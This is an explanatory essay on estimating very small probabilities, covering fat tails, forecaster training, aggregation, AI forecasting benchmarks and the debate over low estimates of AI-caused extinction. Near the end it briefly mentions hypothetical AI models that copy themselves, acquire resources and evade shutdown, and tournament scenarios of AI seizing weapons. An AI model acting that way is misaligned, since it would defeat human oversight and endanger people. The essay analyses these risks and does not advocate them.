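In a common model of fat tails, the chance of a loss larger than K is proportional to K^(−α), and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is greater than 1, the average loss above K is K × α/(α − 1). Even if a forecaster is correct to give a 2% chance of a war that kills more than a million people, the expected toll from such a war depends on α. If α is 3, such wars kill 1.5 million people on average, and the expected toll is 30,000. If α is 1.1, they kill 11 million on average, and the expected toll is 220,000.

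Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, estimate that the tail exponent α for pandemic deaths is below 1, which makes the theoretical average infinite. The world's population limits the possible death toll, but the average still depends mostly on the largest pandemics. Taleb and his coauthors call the use of forecasting tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade".

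Taleb also argues that psychologists are wrong to conclude that people exaggerate rare risks. People asked about floods or botulism may let the possible severity affect their answers, and someone can overestimate a probability while underestimating the expected harm. This is a fair warning about applying laboratory results to real disasters, but it cannot explain all of the compression researchers have found, because some of it appears in judgments of the weather and of simple displays, where nobody is harmed.

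Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgments on questions that would soon have answers, not to measure extreme losses. They conceded that the benefits of training probably shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution depends on unstated probabilities. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risk claims are frivolous, and they limit strict precaution to fat-tailed processes that can multiply and threaten whole systems, as an epidemic can. A strangelet that converted the Earth would also multiply. To decide that an epidemic justifies drastic measures and a strangelet doesn't, one has to judge how likely each is. Without such judgments, Tetlock and colleagues write, anyone with a frightening story could block a new technology.

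Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that a small error in a probability can produce a huge error in the estimated size of a disaster. In the model above, if α is 0.5, the loss that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded is 100 times the loss that has a 1% chance. If α is 2, it is only about three times as large, so confusing 1% with 0.1% matters far more when the tail is fatter. They also asked whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

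The two sides had once written a paper together, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013). In it they agreed that yes-or-no forecasts are easier to handle mathematically, that most real losses vary in size, and that people often confuse the two. Their example was the First World War. A few observers foresaw a war between the great powers, but Taleb and Tetlock write that virtually no one foresaw that it would kill twenty million people. Tetlock and colleagues now say that the paper treated the two approaches as complementary, while Taleb and colleagues say that it meant the opposite.

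Taleb's objection is strongest for wars, pandemics and financial crashes. It is weaker for human extinction, which either happens or doesn't, so a yes-or-no forecast leaves out nothing about its size. For extinction, the main difficulty is judging the probability.

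## What improves judgement of small probabilities?

Finer response scales and comparisons with known risks help people state a small probability, but they don't supply the knowledge needed to estimate it. Researchers have tried to improve that knowledge by training forecasters, splitting events into steps, combining many people's forecasts and, more recently, using AI systems. These methods can all improve forecasts in general, but few studies have tested them on probabilities below 5%, and hardly any below 1%.

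### Training

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to a lesson in each of its four tournaments. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the lesson took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. It taught people to start from base rates, update in proportion to the strength of new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. A later version added advice on politics, including a reminder to allow for accidents and other surprises. Practice also improved accuracy, whether or not people had taken the lesson.

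These gains are weak evidence about whether training improves judgement of small probabilities. If untrained forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.15, a 6% improvement lowers it by 0.009, about 110 times the expected penalty for confusing 1% with 0.1%. Training could therefore have eliminated such confusion or made it worse without visibly changing the result. The tournaments also avoided very unlikely events, and Tetlock has conceded that the benefits of training probably shrink as events become rarer.

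According to earlier research reviewed by Chang and colleagues, warning people about biases does little by itself, while practice with repeated feedback works better. But feedback on rare events is slow and can be misleading. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until it happens, people who say 2% have a worse record than people who say roughly 0%, and there is about an even chance that it will not happen within 34 years.

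Simulations could provide faster feedback. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes exercises in simulated worlds where people practice judging probabilities below 1%, but it does not report a trial. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a similar method that the Forecasting Research Institute is using to test AI systems, based on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same saved position. In 10,000 replays, an event with a 1% chance would happen about 100 times and one with a 0.1% chance about 10 times, so a trainer would know both probabilities fairly well and could correct a trainee immediately. Researchers would have to test separately whether skill learned in a game carries over to forecasting coups or epidemics.

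### Base rates and steps

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, but for rare events the rate depends heavily on which cases they count. Suppose reactors of one design have run for 500 reactor-years without a serious accident. A common rule for small samples, which adds one accident and one accident-free year, gives a yearly chance of 1 in 502, or about 0.2%. If reactors of all designs have had 3 serious accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, the rate is 0.02%. Reactors of the same design are a closer comparison, but their record is too short to show whether the design is safer or more dangerous than average.

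When an event has no useful record, forecasters can split it into steps that do. Suppose a hospital loses all power only if three things happen:

1. The public grid fails at some point in the year (10%).
2. The hospital's generator does not start (5%).
3. The backup batteries also fail (2%).

Multiplying the three gives 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Each step is common enough for engineers to check against records.

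The multiplication is valid only if each percentage is the chance of that step *given that the earlier steps have happened*. Suppose floods cause 2% of grid failures, and half of those floods also ruin the generator and the batteries in the basement. Floods then add 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.1%, which raises the total to about 0.11%. The list can also omit a way to lose all power. If a fire in the hospital's main switch room would cut off every source and has a yearly chance of 0.1%, the total is about 0.21%, or 21 times the first answer.

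People often fail to notice when a list leaves out ways an event could happen, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found when they shortened a list of reasons why a car won't start. Leaving out half of the total probability makes an estimate too low by a factor of two, while overlooking a single shared cause in the hospital example produced an elevenfold error. Checking whether one event could cause several steps to fail may therefore matter more than making the list longer.

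Splitting an event into steps can also reduce compression, but how much depends on what causes the compression. For example, an event with a 0.01% chance might require three steps with chances of 10%, 5% and 2%. If people misread 5% of their memories, they would on average judge the event directly as 5%, but judge the steps as 14%, 9.5% and 6.8%, which multiply to 0.09%. If their judgments instead follow a straight line in log-odds with a slope of 0.6, the direct estimate would be 0.40% and the product of the steps 0.27%, which is hardly better. Either cause would barely distort steps with a chance near 50%.

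Organizers of forecasting contests can also wrongly treat events as independent. ForecastBench (2025) included questions about whether two events would both happen. People had forecast only the separate events, so the organizers multiplied those forecasts as if the events were independent, and acknowledged that this put the humans at a disadvantage. If two events each have a 5% chance, multiplying gives 0.25%, but the chance of both can be as high as 5%, which is the case when they always happen together.

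AI forecasters also reason in steps. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, because success required several things at once, including treatments that work against more than 200 viruses, fast approval and wide use. If four such requirements each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%. If meeting the first raised the chance of each of the others to 80%, it would be about 26%. A second AI system said 8.8% and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, but all three could be neglecting the same dependence between requirements.

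### Combining forecasts

Averaging several people's forecasts usually cancels some of their errors. For small probabilities, the result depends heavily on whether the average is the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of n forecasters' odds, which is the same as averaging their log-odds and converting back to odds.

| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
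|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.10% |
| 0%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0% |

When forecasts of a rare event are combined, one high forecast can dominate the mean, and one extremely low forecast can dominate the geometric mean. Neither has much effect on the median, but a lone forecaster who has noticed a real danger has little effect on it either.

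The best way to average forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they have the same evidence and make random errors in log-odds, the geometric mean of their odds cancels those errors. If they rely on rival theories and nobody can tell which is right, the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is correct, because a theory that implies a 10% chance of disaster adds to the overall risk even if two others imply a negligible chance.

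Many teams then extremise the combined forecast by raising its odds to a power a:

extremised probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

When a is 1, the forecast doesn't change, and larger values push it closer to 0% or 100%. Ville Satopää and colleagues used this kind of correction in 2014 on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. In the same year, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for it. Random errors pull the average forecast toward 50%. Forecasters also hedge because each lacks some information, but the group has more information than any one member.

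Extremising can be dangerous for forecasts of rare events. A power of 2.2, which best corrected the Canadian analysts' forecasts, turns 1% into about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. If 1% was right, this change adds 0.045 to the expected log loss. If 0.004% was right, leaving the forecast at 1% adds only 0.010. Researchers usually choose the power by its effect on the average Brier score, which changes very little with either mistake.

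Extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose everyone knows that 1% of bridges of a certain type fail each year. Three inspectors each find a different warning sign on one bridge, and each raises the estimate to 5%. If the signs are independent, each multiplies the odds of failure by about 5.2, so together they imply a 59% chance. Extremising 5% by raising its odds to the power of 2.2 gives 0.15%. The formula lowers the estimate because it moves forecasts away from 50%, even though all three inspectors found evidence that the risk was above the base rate. For rare events, a safer version would move forecasts away from the base rate, and only when the forecasters have separate information.

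Adding forecasters doesn't always help. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the median of the best 2 to 10 AI forecasters beat the best one alone, but larger groups did worse as weaker systems joined. The contestants disagreed about whether extremising helped.

### Forecasting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring can give forecasters feedback within days, even on questions about the next 25 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe randomly assigning top forecasters to separate teams and scoring each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast.

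Reciprocal scoring assumes that good forecasters can best predict one another by working out the truth. Teams could instead collude or settle on an obvious number, so the organizers need rules that discourage this. In an earlier experiment, reciprocal scores agreed closely with ordinary accuracy scores on short-run questions. The three researchers still treat them as an imperfect substitute for accuracy scores, to be trusted only as far as they reduce random variation or predict real outcomes.

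Reciprocal scoring reduces random disagreement but cannot correct a shared error. If both teams say 1% when the truth is 0.1%, both get perfect scores. If organizers measure the gap between teams in percentage points, a team that predicts 1% when the other says 0.1% is off by less than one point, so it has little reason to think harder. In log-odds, the same mistake is as large as predicting 50% when the other team says 9%.

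Another approach is to find short-run questions whose answers would change a long-run forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people between 2022 and 2023 to develop such questions about AI risk. Forecasts on the short-run questions can be scored, but the link between the answers and the distant event remains a matter of judgment.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still led the best models on ForecastBench by a modest margin. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including one from Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. By October 2026, according to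 *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best AI system scored 68.8, and members of the public averaged 62.8. Always answering 50% scores 50 on this index, and perfect forecasts score 100.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, while AI systems answer new questions every round. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters also objected that with so many AI systems entering, one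 will eventually beat the human score by luck.

The dispute is also about copying market prices. About half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the price they had been shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse than the price and none was reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it, though the superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions. The benchmark's own AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

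Metaculus provides a more up-to-date comparison because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. Its score is 100 times the difference in log score per question. A team of ten AI systems trailed ten professionals by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team trailed by 0.26 that summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

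Together these results are good evidence that AI systems now roughly match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but little evidence about skill with rare events. Adding the expected Brier penalty for confusing 1% with 0.1% to every ForecastBench question would lower a score of 68.9 by only about 0.01. The Metaculus score, by contrast, can depend too much on a single rare event. If one team gave an event 1%, the other gave it 0.1%, and it happened, the first team would gain 230 points on that question. Averaged over the 99 questions in the spring contest, that is 2.3 points per question, which is more than the gap between the teams.

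The evidence on whether AI forecasters avoid extreme probabilities is mixed. Good Judgment describes a US interest-rate decision in September 2025 for which superforecasters said a cut was certain, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and an AI system's fell below 90%. The cut happened, but a single decision is weak evidence. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models' stated forecasts were overconfident. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that systems like the company's are sometimes too confident. AI systems also give low probabilities when asked. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, and they answered 1% and 2.2%.

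AI systems could make forecasts of rare events much cheaper to collect. The forecast about respiratory infections cost $8. At that price, the 630 forecasts needed to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance would cost about $5,000. De Neufville says an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. Dominus reports that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, which suggests that more than 1,500 such questions have already resolved. Researchers could score them separately, although a system that had seen the price might be repeating the market's judgment.

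Making more forecasts does not create more independent events, however. Thousands of questions about one election or financial crisis would amount to only a few independent tests, and errors in recording the outcomes would make it harder to tell 1% from 0.1%. Questions about the past are plentiful, but a model may have learned the answers in training. To avoid this, Dai and colleagues tested their method for correcting AI forecasts on 1,614 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. If a tenth of those events had a true chance of 1%, only one or two of that tenth would be expected to happen.

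A good record on one subject may also fail to carry over to another. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander considers AI progress one area where the usual methods fail for both people and machines. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and by November it had solved one.

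## What does this mean for low estimates of AI catastrophe?

The best-known low estimate of the danger from AI comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organizers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. They also asked about AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

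| By | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only 8 times for 2100. Most of the gap for 2100 concerns whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. The superforecasters' extinction figure is 18% of their catastrophe figure, and the experts' is 25%. Dividing medians is a rough method, but it implies that the groups differed almost sixfold on the probability of a catastrophe and only 1.4-fold on the probability that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. Several teams defended low numbers by pointing out how hard it would be to kill people on remote islands or in isolated tribes,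 but the two groups largely agreed on how likely a catastrophe was to lead to extinction.

### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. The lowest nonzero estimate from a superforecaster was about one in 100 billion, and six superforecasters answered zero.

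The answers vary so widely that the combined estimate depends heavily on how they are averaged. When each participant's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is converted to a yearly chance and zeros are excluded, the mean is 0.12% a year, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. The mean is 22 times the geometric mean.

Later studies have covered other outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned participants, all experts in the field, put it at 20%.

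The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The experts made separate forecasts for slow AI progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

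MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continued.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in the 22-person project | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
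| Concerned experts in the same project | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Median LEAP expert, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Median LEAP expert, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
| Median LEAP expert | AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% |
| Median LEAP superforecaster | AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 70% |
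| 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or comparable intangible harm, by 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from their definitions. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the survey of 272 experts. So would a pandemic that killed 2 million people, but it would have to kill 400 times as many to count in LEAP's question about 10% of humanity. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction because it usually includes a permanent loss of human control over the future.

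Public debate also mixes these definitions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic and puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could describe many outcomes that most people would survive.

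### Reasons to think 0.38% is too high

People in general overestimate small probabilities. If superforecasters and experts did so as much as a log-odds line with a slope of 0.6 implies, the superforecasters' 0.38% would correspond to a true chance of about 1 in 11,000, and the experts' 3% to about 0.3%.

That correction is probably far too strong for experienced forecasters. Superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project lost accuracy when researchers rounded their lowest forecasts up to 7%, so those forecasts were justifiably low, at least in the range researchers could test. Random errors also tend to make low forecasts too low when events are sorted by forecast instead of by true risk.

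The percentage format may also have inflated some estimates, since the public's estimates fell sharply when the institute changed the format and added examples. But even without the new format, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million.

In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at 0.004%, and that the superforecasters' figure was virtually identical. This is about half the chance implied by how long mammal species typically last. The participants could therefore use very small numbers sensibly when they had a record to reason from, and the experts did not give higher numbers than the superforecasters for every risk.

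The tournament's background material may have influenced the answers on AI. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. A participant without a firm view could easily have ended up near that number, and so might one who thought 5% was alarmist and wanted to stay below it. The experts' median of 3% is close enough to 5% that this is a serious worry. The superforecasters' median is more than ten times lower than 5%, so the list influenced them less, though it may still have raised their estimates.

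The mix of participants could also have raised the estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about human extinction is common. Karger recalled that three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks were not real. Their absence would have made the superforecasters' median slightly too high. But he said the most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they preferred spending their time reducing the risks.

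### Reasons to think 0.38% is too low

The superforecasters' record on AI is the clearest evidence that they erred in the other direction. They underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts did. They also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the experts expected $65 million. By September 2024, Karger thought both figures would prove too low, and that the superforecasters' figure would be further off.

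A later survey of the tournament's participants allows a rough estimate of how much this error matters. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The organizers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
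|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| From any cause, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The first row differs slightly from the tournament's main figures because only some participants answered the later survey. If a typical superforecaster became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise about fourfold, but the experts' estimate would still be six times as high. Doubt about the arrival of powerful AI therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement.

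Superforecasters have since moved much closer to the experts on AI progress. In 2022 they expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel now gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median superforecaster expects it by 2047, three years earlier than the median expert does.

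These answers imply a 40% to 80% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying that by the 1% risk in the table gives an extinction risk of about 0.4% to 0.8%, two to four times the 0.225% in the first row. The calculation combines medians from different groups, and LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so it shows only the approximate size of the correction. LEAP's experts estimated that rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would, which is a similar ratio.

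AI has continued to improve quickly. Between April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts of experts and superforecasters were both about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Another reason to think the estimate is too low is that it leaves little room for error. If the concerned experts are right, the chance of an existential catastrophe is around 20%. Someone who estimates 0.12%, as the skeptics in the same project did, can give those experts at most a 0.6% chance of being right. Giving them even a 5% chance would imply an estimate of at least 1%. Justifying a lower figure would require arguing that the experts reached 20% for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as worried people being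 more likely to enter the field.

Forecasters can also overlook ways for an event to happen. The tournament's teams discussed AI that seizes weapons, designs pathogens or builds tiny self-replicating machines. They argued that AI would need a motive to hunt down survivors. But a disaster that changed the atmosphere or ended farming could kill remote groups without anyone pursuing them. Nobody has measured how much such omissions usually lower experienced forecasters' estimates on questions like this.

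### Which way the errors point

The known errors call for corrections in opposite directions, and their sizes for experienced forecasters are mostly guesses. Underestimated AI progress might justify raising the 0.38% estimate two- to fourfold. Compression might justify lowering it by a factor of about 40 if superforecasters compressed probabilities as strongly as in the calculation above, but by little or nothing if they behaved as they did in earlier tournaments. Allowing for the chance that the concerned experts are right could raise it fivefold or more, depending entirely on how seriously one takes them. Nobody can work out from these figures whether the estimate should go up or down overall.

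The direction of the error is easier to judge for the smallest estimates, which are very probably lower than anyone should have believed in 2022. Reasoning about a new technology is not reliable enough to support numbers this low. A forecaster who says one in 100 billion is giving the concerned experts at most a one in 20 billion chance of being right. The superforecasters' median of one in a million for 2030 allows a higher chance, but the same forecasters turned out within three years to have misjudged the speed of AI progress.

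### Whether a good record helps

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' accuracy so far therefore does not help in choosing between high and low estimates of AI risk.

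This result does not show that skill is irrelevant to long-run risk, because the people who worried most about AI and those who worried least gave similar answers to most of the short-run questions, so the outcomes could not favor either side by much. If worried people gave each event a 30% chance and others gave it 25%, it would take about 470 independent questions for the evidence to favor the worried people by 20 to 1, even if 30% were always the correct probability.

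The 22 participants in the project looked for better questions and found few. They each spent 25 to 100 hours on the subject and chose the short-run events they thought would change their minds most. Karger reported that the best of these questions could be expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 25-point gap between the groups by 2030.

The two groups agreed more about AI progress than about danger. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction and a halving of the population with a large drop in well-being. If the skeptics' 0.12% risk by 2100 continued at the same rate, it would reach only about 1.5% in 1,000 years.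 Their low estimate for 2100 may therefore reflect a belief that the danger is further off, although the broader set of outcomes explains part of the difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. People may differ in how fragile they think civilization is, which would reasonably affect all three estimates. They may also differ in how they use numbers, with one person writing 1% and another 0.01% to mean "very unlikely". If so, some of the disagreement in AI estimates comes from how people use numbers.

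The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth at this had a median of about 0.09% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. This supports low estimates only if people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at judging danger. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. They are a small community that has discussed forecasts for years, so familiarity could explain the advantage.

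Karger and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers suggest that these participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when they could not be proved wrong soon. This is plausible, but a person who expects powerful AI to arrive in 2045 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Skeptics also lack feedback on their forecasts for 2100, so the explanation could apply to them as well.

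Skilled forecasters also disagree among themselves. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, eleven forecasters from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record in forecasting contests, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% on average, with individual answers from 4% to 98%. Superforecasters gave 1% on a similar assumption. Their estimate covered only extinction, and only up to 2100, but these differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

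### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore such estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgment. For extinction from AI, they argue, no past case is similar enough, no theory covers the behavior of future technology and governments, and no forecaster has a record of skill at this kind of question.

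They also think the estimates are probably inflated. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people worried about extinction are more likely than others to take up forecasting. Unlike wrong beliefs about elections, wrong beliefs about extinction would not soon be exposed. They add that the tournament's published medians may now act as a reference point for later forecasters, who could then agree without any new evidence.

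Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them aside. They argue that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom on the basis of a high estimate must justify it, while nobody is proposing restrictions on the basis of a low one. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to make the case for a law, but it is not evidence that the estimates are too high. A commenter on the essay objected that uncertainty should also make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident that restricting AI development would make matters worse.

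Other forecasters defend giving even rough numbers, because words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Numbers also make contradictions easier to spot. Suppose someone estimates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI and a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, but says such an attack would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates cannot all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's estimate of one in a million.

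The skeptics in the 22-person project passed a test of this kind. They gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. Such a finding would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1%. This scenario therefore contributes 0.01 percentage points (1% of 1%) to their risk estimate, which is consistent with their 0.1% total. A consistent estimate can still be wrong, but it lets others see which events should change it.

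Karger takes a position between these two. In the interview, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and warned that the truth may lie outside the range of both groups. In a 2022 research plan, Karger and colleagues called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-run substitutes are hard to find. Karger still thinks the numbers are worth publishing, because officials who debate AI policy rely on some estimate, stated or not, and a published one gives them something specific to dispute.

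Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating 0.38% or 3% as a measurement. Their case against using any number is weaker, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a belief about the risk. Someone who rejects both figures still has to decide whether the risk is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million, which would justify very different policies.

### When the difference matters for a decision

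Karger suggests testing whether a decision changes when one group's estimate replaces the other's. If the same choice is best at 0.3% and at 3%, the disagreement does not matter for that choice. The disagreement did matter in Matt Clancy's analysis of the returns to scientific research, where the results depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' estimates or the experts'.

The table applies the test to a hypothetical measure that cuts the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth. It assumes a population of 8 billion and values each life saved at $1 million.

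| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.8 million | $0.8 trillion |
| 0.38% | 30 million | 3 million | $3 trillion |
| 3% | 240 million | 24 million | $24 trillion |

A safety-testing program that costs $100 billion would be worth its cost at all three estimates. A $2 trillion measure would be worth it at 0.38% and 3% but not at 0.1%, and a $10 trillion measure only at the experts' 3%. At the superforecasters' estimate for 2030, one in a million, any of these measures would be worth only $0.8 billion, less than even the testing program costs. Telling 1% from 0.1% therefore matters for decisions about the most expensive measures, while decisions about nearly all measures depend on telling 0.1% from one in a million.

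The result depends just as much on how well the measure works. If it cut the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, every value in the last column would be ten times smaller, and the $100 billion program would no longer be worth its cost if the risk were 0.1%. Policymakers may know even less about the measure's effectiveness than about the risk itself.

Slowing AI development could also cause deaths by delaying its benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists expect rapid progress to prevent more than a million deaths from diseases that nobody can now eradicate. Suppose a delay would cause one million deaths and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. It would prevent more deaths than it caused if the risk was above 0.125%, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should oppose the delay and someone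 who puts it at 0.38% should support it.

A policymaker who cannot tell which group is right should use the mean of the estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. If 0.38% and 3% get equal weight, the mean is 1.7%, which makes the measure worth about $13.5 trillion and justifies the $10 trillion version. If the experts have only a one in four chance of being right, the mean is about 1.0%, which is too low to justify that version. The mean depends mostly on the higher estimate, so the policymaker gains more from finding out whether 3% is credible than from refining 0.38%.

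These calculations count only the 8 billion people alive today. Some philosophers would also count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which could justify spending almost any amount to avert even a one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They recommend policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The testing program would meet that standard if the ordinary fraud and accidents it prevented would have cost more than the program itself.

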